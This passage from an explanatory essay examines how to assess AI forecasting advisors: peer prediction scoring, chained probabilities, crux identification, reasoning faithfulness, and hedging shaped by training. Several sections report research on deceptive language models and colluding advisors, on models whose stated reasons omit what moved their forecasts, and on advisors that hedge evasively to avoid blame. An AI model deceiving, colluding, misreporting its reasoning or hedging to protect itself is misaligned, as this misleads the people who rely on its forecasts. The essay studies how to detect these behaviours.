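The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The others are scored against the market's closing probability, so they can be paid without waiting until 2040 to see whether colds have halved. Suppose the market's probability stands at 7% and will close at 12%. A forecaster who moves it to 10% earns 0.014, and one who moves it to 12% earns 0.016, the most possible. Leaving it at 7% earns nothing, and moving it to 20% loses 0.007.

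The last forecaster must know much more than the one being paid. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's evidence supports 49%, but different evidence could have led it to 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe whatever it reads. If the score only measures closeness to the next report, the first forecaster expects −0.693 for honestly saying 49% and a better score, −0.055, for falsely saying 99%, because the next forecaster will then say about 99% too.

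Such lies have little lasting effect if enough evidence arrives later. If every later forecaster has independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' bound on the distortion after k of them is 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ. The bound falls below one percentage point after 21 such forecasters. A market of AI advisors might have thousands of participants and still lack 21 independent sources of evidence.

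### Laboratory evidence

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business, because the experimental evidence is thin. One of the better results is for a form of reciprocal scoring. In a 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger and others, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. Those paid more for matching superforecasters' predictions were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and not significantly worse than those paid according to the outcomes. But they were trying to match experts' forecasts, which is easier to do honestly than matching a group no better at forecasting than their own.

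In a 2014 test of peer prediction, participants played a simple version over many rounds and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People on a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

We can't learn much from several other tests because the participants had no knowledge to reveal. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary prediction market, but none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions. In a 2020 study of peer prediction for long-term forecasting, every group's average error was larger than random guessing would produce. In another 2020 experiment, self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but very few participants passed a test on the rules.

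In most experiments on the truth serum, people were told that honesty would maximise their reward, but not why. This often made answers more honest, but the same assurance would probably have worked with any scoring method, or none. When researchers used the truth serum to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices, the scores were erratic. For Australian oil prices, forecasts of an 11–25% rise and of a rise above 50% both earned high scores, while forecasts in the range between them, 26–50%, earned a negative one.

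Such scores may be more useful for filling gaps in a track record. Lehmann describes a method that scores forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes, and forecasts on open questions by their distance from the group's combined forecast. On data from two forecasting tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters better than scoring resolved questions alone, especially when few had resolved. The scores on open questions worked very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other.

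### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models with 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. A scoring model calculates how much one model's answer helps it predict another model's answer. The scoring model is not given the correct answers and can be much weaker than the models it scores.

The training experiment began by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter judge model's direct ratings of each answer worked less well.

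Qiu and colleagues found that, surprisingly, weak scorers resisted deception better than strong ones. Judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the scorer. They explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. Whether a witness is honest or lying matters more to a weak juror, who depends on the testimony, than to a capable one who can work out the answer alone.

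The detailed results are less consistent. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored its deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter scorer and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 for a half-billion-parameter scorer but −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter one. An auditor would have to choose a scorer by trying several on questions with known answers.

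The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. None of the questions required a forecast. Questions about treaties and elections are probably more like the subjects where the method did badly than like mathematics.

### Conventional answers and copies of one model

These methods can reward unconventional answers, despite critics' worry that they favor conventional ones. In the merger example, the advisor with unusual evidence earned more by reporting it, though that result depends on the scorer knowing how the two advisors' evidence is related. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and scorers start from the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. They also prove an approximate version for participants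 with different priors, if the pool is large and representative.

Collusion is a more serious problem, and these theorems don't rule it out. If both advisors in the merger example always report "no block", a scorer who still expects honesty gives each of them a score of ln(0.784/0.74) = 0.057 every time. Honest advisors average 0.013. A scorer who knows about the arrangement can predict every report and gives them zero, so the defence works only if the scorer finds out. Self-resolving markets have a similar safeguard, since forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing after the first report.

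In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter scorer penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deception once two of the four were deceptive. A much smaller scorer was more reliable, giving mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. To check whether the method merely rewards similarity to the majority, they also used models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weaker scorers still did better.

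Comparing advisors can fail as a check when they are copies of one model, even if they neither collude nor lie. Suppose the two advisors in the merger example are copies that read the same documents, so their evidence always points the same way. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, and the average score rises from 0.013 to 0.57, although the two reports together contain no more information about the merger than one does. The theorem still applies, so honesty is an equilibrium, but honest advisors report whatever they believe, including any mistake that both copies learned in training.

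An auditor can reduce this problem by treating all copies of a model as one participant and comparing each report only with reports from unrelated models that used different evidence. Checking even a few outcomes also helps because, as Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the chance of a check is small. An auditor who can investigate only one claim in twenty could therefore choose claims at random after the advisors have reported, and score those claims against what the investigations find.

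## What stated reasons add to a probability

FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% probability of halving colds by 2040. That number alone would leave a donor with nothing to investigate, but the system also gave reasons and 212 sources, many of which the donor can check before the outcome is known.

One reason FutureSearch's system gave was that air cleaning has a mixed record, since a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. This appears to be *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), which tested the lights in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. Residents had 9% fewer infections with the lights on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23% fewer to 9% more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it was too small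 to rule out a modest benefit. A later, unplanned analysis of the trend over the whole study found 12.2% fewer infections per week (p = 0.004). The system described the main result correctly but left out this favourable one, although a 12.2% reduction is still small for a project that needs infections to fall by half.

Another reason the system gave, that $500 million probably couldn't pay for late-stage trials, approval and mass deployment, doesn't apply because Intercept never planned to pay for all of that. It expects drug companies to take over after mid-stage trials, and the real risk is that they won't.

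The system also counted poor surveillance of colds against the project. Poor surveillance makes the question less likely to resolve as "yes", but it doesn't make people catch more colds. A donor who cares about colds rather than the question's wording should leave this reason out.

### Multiplying the steps

According to Astral Codex Ten, the system's explanation described a "tough conjunctive chain", meaning several things must all go right. The explanation didn't give a probability for each step, so the numbers below are invented. Each is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

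| Step | Ten points lower | Estimate | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators approve a broad preventative in time | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Enough people use it, and enough buildings clean their air | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Infections then fall by half | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Surveillance can show the fall | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| All four | 2.9% | 7% | 14.4% |

Without the surveillance step, the estimate is 10%. A donor who requires at least an 8% chance would therefore decline to give based on the original question, but would give based on the question that matters to them.

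Small errors in the steps can produce a large error in the overall probability, because the errors multiply. If the true probability of each of the four steps is 1.2 times the estimate, the true overall probability is 1.2⁴ = 2.07 times the estimate. Four independent errors of about that size in random directions would partly cancel, typically leaving the overall estimate off by a factor of about 1.4, but an error shared by all the steps, such as general pessimism about biotechnology, doesn't cancel.

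Splitting the forecast into steps still helps, because some steps have better data than the forecast as a whole. For example, drug approvals have a base rate, and Intercept calls 60% a realistic ceiling for uptake, based on existing vaccines.

But a chain can also mislead. In August 2015, Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that after Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

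Yudkowsky mainly objects that people don't properly imagine the earlier steps succeeding. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. If regulators have approved a spray that prevents three-quarters of respiratory infections, the biology has turned out easier than expected, and people may be keener to use it than their present habits suggest.

People also forget that the same result may come about in other ways. The question is whether infections will halve for any reason, including work outside Intercept. The University of Oxford (2026) describes a £57 million British programme in which 11 teams are trying to make medicines that give lasting protection against many respiratory viruses. If work outside Intercept had an independent 3% chance of halving colds, and the 7% covered only Intercept, the total probability would be 1 − 0.93 × 0.97 = 9.8%.

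The system also said at the end of its explanation that a halving would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The donor should ask whether the 7% allows for such acceleration. If the 7% assumes none, and there is a 30% chance of an acceleration that would raise the probability of a halving to 15%, the overall probability is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 7% = 9.4%.

Yudkowsky's last criticism is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so listing more steps can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, ten steps at 70% each multiply to about 2.8%.

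NECSI, a research institute for complex systems, blames Silver's error on treating the stages as independent. It also notes that every candidate faces difficulties, which suggests checking whether all the candidates' chances add up to about 100%. If each of the 17 main Republican candidates had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win the nomination.

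Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to calling the method a fallacy. One had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, and reported that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. The method is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened and the calculation includes every route to the outcome.

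*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that automates this kind of breakdown by telling an AI forecaster to split a question into one to five subquestions. Other forecasters answer these without seeing the main question, so they can't adjust their answers to fit a preferred overall probability. But they won't know which earlier steps to assume unless the subquestion states them.

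### What would change the estimate

A donor can also ask the advisor which facts, known as cruxes, would change its forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name their cruxes in advance.

The researchers had a small OpenAI model forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, from scouting reports on the teams. They compared each game's nine forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also gave the same model all the reports and asked it to predict what those questions would be. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one question it predicted was whether free throws would be decisive. One question on which the forecasts actually disagreed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

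Reber and colleagues pooled the predicted and actual cruxes for each game and grouped those that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels at random. So the predictions matched the actual cruxes less well than a random sample of the pool would have, because they mostly resembled one another. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer to chance (18.8% against 25.1%) but still missed most of the actual ones.

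The gap also appeared with three other families of models, and on 15 Metaculus questions about politics, economics and science. On those questions, the model that predicted the cruxes wasn't given the forecasters' web searches, which may explain some of its failure. The study counted every crux equally, so it doesn't show whether the missed ones would have moved the forecasts much.

*CruxBench* (2026) measures the importance of a proposed crux directly, by how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. On 293 questions, weaker models did no better than a random baseline, but cruxes from the better models generally improved later forecasts.

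Running an advisor several times and comparing its reasons is therefore better than asking it once what would change its mind. But the comparison won't reveal an assumption that every run shares, such as one that leaves the British programme out of all of them.

Some steps in the chain for colds can be tested long before 2040. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 French nursing homes. Its second phase is planned to end in April 2026. Hidden filters block the light in some devices, so staff and residents can't tell which ones work. A large reduction in infections would be a good reason to raise the estimate for air cleaning. Metaculus' *How many cluster-randomized trials will be published before 2027* asks about trials of far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that Intercept hopes to use in occupied rooms. Five forecasters'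 combined estimate was 1.73 trials. The question covers whether evidence is coming, but not whether it will be favourable.

### When the argument may be wrong

Even a careful reader can miss a flaw in an argument, and for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than the argument's conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

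P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The second term is a floor under the estimate. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

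Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the times they administer a drug.

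They suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. The argument is sound only if all three are, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

If an argument depends on three independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, it still has about a 3% chance of failing. A good theory doesn't prevent a mistake in a later step. For example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

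When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the argument behind that figure had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁷, and nobody can be that sure about the effect of an unknown mistake.

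Nearly any correction to a one in a billion estimate raises it, because there is almost no room below it. This is true even if a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower a probability very close to 100%. A second, independent argument can reduce the floor. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the floor in the example drops to one in a billion. Arguments from copies of the same AI model wouldn't count as independent.

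The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. Someone who always guesses one in a thousand will assign a one in a million chance to any disaster, however absurd. The guess should depend on how plausible the disaster was before anyone argued against it.

The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities, where Ord and colleagues expect it to change 10% to something like 10.001%. But an AI advisor's argument about politics is far less reliable than a physicist's calculation, so even FutureSearch's 1% for an AI treaty may need a large correction. The user can calculate it with the earlier formula for mixing an advisor's number with a prior, setting the weight to the chance that the argument is sound.

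### Belief and plausibility

A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting this separately, using two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of seen sides that have a star.

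An advisor could report three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), so two advisors could both give colds a 7% chance while reporting different amounts of ignorance.

| | C (belief) | N | I (ignorance) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor with thorough evidence | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.07 | 7% |
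| Advisor with little evidence | 0.007 | 0.093 | 0.90 | 0.907 | 7% |

The donor has more reason to pay for further research after hearing from the second advisor, because new evidence could change that advisor's forecast a great deal. The three numbers can also help identify where people disagree. Lohn shows that someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% could have the same belief in it, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

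Lohn would keep asking for a probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. These questions are easy to add, but it is hard to hold anyone to the answers. A probability of 7% can be scored against the outcome, whereas an advisor that reports a belief of 0.007 and a plausibility of 0.907 will look reasonable whatever happens.

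The result of combining several advisors' answers also depends on the rule used. Suppose two experts report no ignorance and give a catastrophe 15% and 20%. Dempster's rule, the standard one, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest, which gives a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also accepts that people may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities, because they have had more practice with probabilities.

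### Do the stated reasons produce the number?

The donor found a mistake in FutureSearch's reasoning about money. Correcting it should change the 7% only if the mistake affected that number. It may not have, because a language model can write an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model answered open questions, such as which court would hold a hearing, and gave a probability that its answer was right. Most prompts included five news articles. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time, ran each prompt three times, and measured how much the probability and the written reasoning changed.

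Researchers removed an article from the prompt in 1,303 cases across 354 questions. In 460 cases, this moved the average probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs of the same prompt. Across all cases, the changes in probability and in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215.

The study compared texts by their shared words and characters, which can miss a change of meaning when the wording stays similar. It also ran each prompt only three times, so chance could explain some of the shifts in probability. The 23% is therefore an approximate figure for one small model, and a commercial advisor's rate could be quite different.

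The model disclosed the influence of fake evidence more often. Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article's claims and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and accepted the claims without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. A reader could usually see which source had misled the model, but would still have to find out that the source was false, however many citations the model gave.

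To test how much reasoning mattered, the researchers had a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the main test questions, this answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. On two other sets, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning hardly changed the model's confidence and improved its accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. The forecasts were therefore largely fixed before the model began to reason.

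This doesn't show that the reasons were false, because a model could absorb the articles while reading the prompt and then describe their influence accurately. Unlike these models, FutureSearch's system searches the web as it works, so its reasoning can affect what it reads next.

Sarfati and colleagues also applied probes to the smaller model. These small classifiers used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether its answer was correct. When the researchers removed or added articles, changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

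The 0.565 includes the cases with fake articles, while the 0.215 for written reasoning doesn't, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A probe also doesn't identify the reason for a change, but it is more clearly useful for calibration. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe roughly halved the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.093 to 0.044. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which a developer has but a user of a commercial advisor usually doesn't.

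An outsider can use the removal test instead if they can control the advisor's sources. The donor could rerun the forecast for colds without the ultraviolet trial, or with a correct account of Intercept's budget. At about eight dollars a run, ten runs of each version would cost $160. If the average stays at 7%, the budget mistake probably wasn't important.

### Good reasons and accurate forecasts

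Reasons can be informative even if they didn't produce the number, so one might judge a forecaster by the quality of the reasons given. Some evidence from human forecasters supports this. Karvetski and colleagues found in *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* that the best forecasters' explanations mention more comparison classes and do more to weigh conflicting views. These habits may be a sign of skill in people because they take effort to acquire, but a language model can produce the same style whether or not its forecast is good.

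The evidence is less encouraging for models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. They trained several versions of one model to give accurate probabilities. The version that reasoned in writing did slightly worse than the one that answered at once, and the most accurate version produced only a number. Another version agreed most closely with experts about which experiments were relevant. These questions were narrow, and the evidence was supplied. Written reasons may help more when a question needs research, as they did when Yuan and colleagues' small model used them to revise related forecasts.

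Good explanations can also make readers too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for tasks such as answering law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Readers of a forecast, which the study didn't test, are in a worse position because nobody can look up the answer. This is another reason for a donor to settle on a prior before asking, and to check a few sources afterwards instead of judging the explanation by how convincing it sounds.

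An organisation can hold forecasters accountable for how they reason or for how their forecasts turn out. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared these policies in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned forecasters. Forecasters judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people more accurate. Combining the two policies produced better forecasts than accountability for reasoning alone and better knowledge sharing than accountability for outcomes alone.

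The forecasters in that tournament learned from questions that resolved within months. Anyone who now judges the forecast for colds has only its reasoning to go on. A company could still judge its advisor by outcomes on questions that resolve soon, and have reviewers check the sources and arithmetic on those that take longer. The reviewers should know which facts they are checking, because a general mark for good reasoning could reward the advisor for sounding careful.

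## Evasive hedging and where it comes from

An advisor may sound careful because its evidence is weak, or because a careful answer is harder to fault. If a donor asks whether colds will halve by 2040, an honest advisor might say 7% and explain which trial results would change that estimate. An evasive advisor could call a halving "possible", weigh the many cold viruses against Intercept's budget without giving an estimate, or refuse to answer on the grounds that nobody can predict 2040. It could also say 35% when its evidence supports 7%.

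These answers are evasive hedging only if they protect the advisor and don't reflect its evidence. A 50% forecast is honest for a fair coin, and refusing to answer makes sense if a question is too unclear to resolve. A reader therefore usually can't recognise evasion from a single answer. The 35% answer is the hardest to recognise as evasive because it looks like any other forecast.

### What people mean by "likely"

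In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told Kent he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

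Some expressions of probability are clearer than others. In a questionnaire on 41 of them, 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed about what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers also consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did, so they could take a warning less seriously than the analysts intended.

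The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now ties words to ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to use these terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
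| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

This helps readers who know the scale but loses information. "Very unlikely" covers 7%, 8.8% and 19%, so a donor who requires at least an 8% chance can't tell from the phrase whether to give. The scale also has no term for a risk of one in a thousand. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for revising the scale to make it more useful to readers and easier for analysts to use.

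*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each phrase that expresses confidence as a spread of probabilities instead of a single value, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. The team's software first corrects a model's confidence using past results, then rewrites the answer with phrases whose spread matches the corrected confidence. However, the team used language models in place of human readers when it built its list of phrases, so people might read the rewritten answers differently. An AI advisor can avoid this problem by giving a number.

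### Why hedging pays

Suppose an advisor believes that two countries have a 10% chance of signing a treaty. If it says 10%, its expected Brier score is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

An advisor that says 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens. Honesty is much better on average, but if the countries sign, the honest advisor does worse, scoring 0.81. Saying 50% has the best possible worst case.

A judge who punishes only conspicuous failures therefore rewards hedging. Suppose a client drops any advisor that scores worse than 0.5 on a single claim. The honest advisor has a 10% chance of losing the client on each claim, and an 88% chance of losing the client within 20 independent claims like this one. The hedger never loses the client, although its average score is almost three times as bad.

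Milder blame shifts the forecast less. Suppose the client counts the squared error k times as heavily if the event happens, because a surprise is more noticeable than an event that fails to occur. An advisor that believes q and reports p then has an expected penalty of

kq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = kq / (kq + 1 − q). With a belief of 10%, the best report is 10% if k is 1, 25% if k is 3, and 50% if k is 9. Real clients may well judge this way. Participants in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment marked down a physician after an unlucky operation, although they had known the risk.

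The other evasions are even safer for the advisor, because nobody can calculate a Brier score for "possible", a list of considerations or a refusal. If an auditor averages only the scores of numerical forecasts, the advisor can avoid giving numbers on awkward questions without worsening its average.

### Written rules against hedging

ODNI tells analysts to give every judgement that would be useful to the reader, and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of error. AI developers have written similar rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence. It also tells them to generally avoid deliberate vagueness, though they may openly decline to answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident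 wrong answer.

OpenAI's ranking suits questions with a known answer, but it could encourage hedging if a grader applied it to forecasts. If an event happened after an advisor gave it a 10% chance, the grader might treat the claim as confident and wrong, and so rank it below a refusal, even if the evidence supported exactly 10%. Written rules also have little effect if training rewards something else.

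### What training does to expressions of doubt

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Early studies found that this process discourages models from expressing doubt.

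Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a public reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, those that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and those that expressed doubt averaged −1.86. The human preferences behind the reward model were much less lopsided, with expressions of doubt appearing in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. In the GPT and Llama families, models without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

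Stated confidence scores show the same bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to copies of the same answer. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer. After this kind of training, small models mostly rated their confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions gave a wider range of ratings.

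Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) then reported the opposite problem in *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs OpenAI's o3 ten times on each question and combines the results. The system's forecasts were too close to 50%, and changing the prompt did little to help. The researchers suspected RLHF but didn't test whether it was the cause.

Their examples aren't very convincing. In one, the system had to forecast whether a swimmer would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It noted that the record had stood for 14 years, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. But that month included the Paris Olympics, when the record was more likely than usual to be broken, so 97% may have been sensible. In another example, the system gave a corporate bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, when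 the historical rate was about 61%. The index rose, but that is little evidence that 60% was too low.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that models were cautious. On events that happened, most models gave lower probabilities than the prediction market, and Llama 4 Scout was less confident even when the market was nearly certain. But a model would show the same pattern if it gave every event a lower probability than the market, so evidence of a drift towards 50% also has to include events that didn't happen.

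Training can certainly produce evasion when the grader notices errors more readily than omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe images, using another model as the judge. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the model learned to write shorter descriptions with fewer false details, but it also left out more of what was in the picture. Scoring individual details gave a better balance. The researchers also multiplied the reward by

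exp(−c × max(0, n − f)),

where n is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", f is a free allowance, and c sets the severity. With c at 0.2, three phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 45%. This is reasonable for images, where the judge can check what is there. A forecaster could satisfy the same rule by dropping "possibly" and saying 50%.

### Why the findings differ

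The early studies and the forecasting reports measured different things. Zhou's and Leng's teams looked at confidence in an answer, mostly to factual questions, where doubt often reflects ignorance. A forecast is a probability for an event, and someone can be very confident that this probability is close to 50%. Because of this distinction, ODNI doesn't let analysts give a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. So RLHF could make a model sound more confident in its answers while pulling its forecasts towards 50%.

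The effect of training also differs between models. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance of success in invented situations and, separately, for the chance of failure. They compared 11 models before and after the later stages of training, which include learning from preferences. This training lowered the sum of the two answers by 5.6 to 16.2 percentage points in all five Qwen models and raised it by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models.

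A sum above 100% means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama interpret it as optimism, but the sum treats success and failure alike. It also can't be used to detect a drift towards 50%, because answers of 35% and 65% add up to 100% even if the evidence supports 7% and 93%. The experiment does show that developers' training methods can move probabilities in opposite directions, so they shouldn't all be assumed to have the same effect.

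### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

A developer can try to undo the drift afterwards. Alur and colleagues use a form of Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction:

corrected forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

If a is above 1, every forecast except 50% moves closer to 0% or 100%. They set a to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

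The correction helped their system, but it made GPT-5.1's forecasts slightly worse when Yuan and colleagues tried it as an alternative to their own method of reconciling related forecasts.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecasts corrected | Averages of ten runs | Single runs |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

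Averaging may explain much of the difference. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their combined evidence supports 84%, but their average is 70%. The correction raises the average to 81%, much closer to 84%. An average can therefore be too close to 50% even if neither forecaster hedged.

The superforecasters haven't been through RLHF, but Alur and colleagues found that their combined forecasts also improved when pushed away from 50%. The best value of a was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system, so the AI system may have had some additional drift toward 50%. But most of the benefit could come from correcting for the effect of averaging forecasts.

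Some single runs have the opposite problem, because random variation makes them too extreme. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0100, which implies that a run typically differed from the average by about ten percentage points. The equivalent figure for Alur and colleagues' system is about 6.5 points. If a run gives 80% when the model's average is 70%, the correction raises it to 92%.

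The prompt doesn't explain why the correction failed. It included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have made GPT-5.1 more cautious and the correction more useful. But GPT-5.1 is also a newer model, and it answered different questions. Yuan and colleagues didn't report whether the small deterioration was statistically significant.

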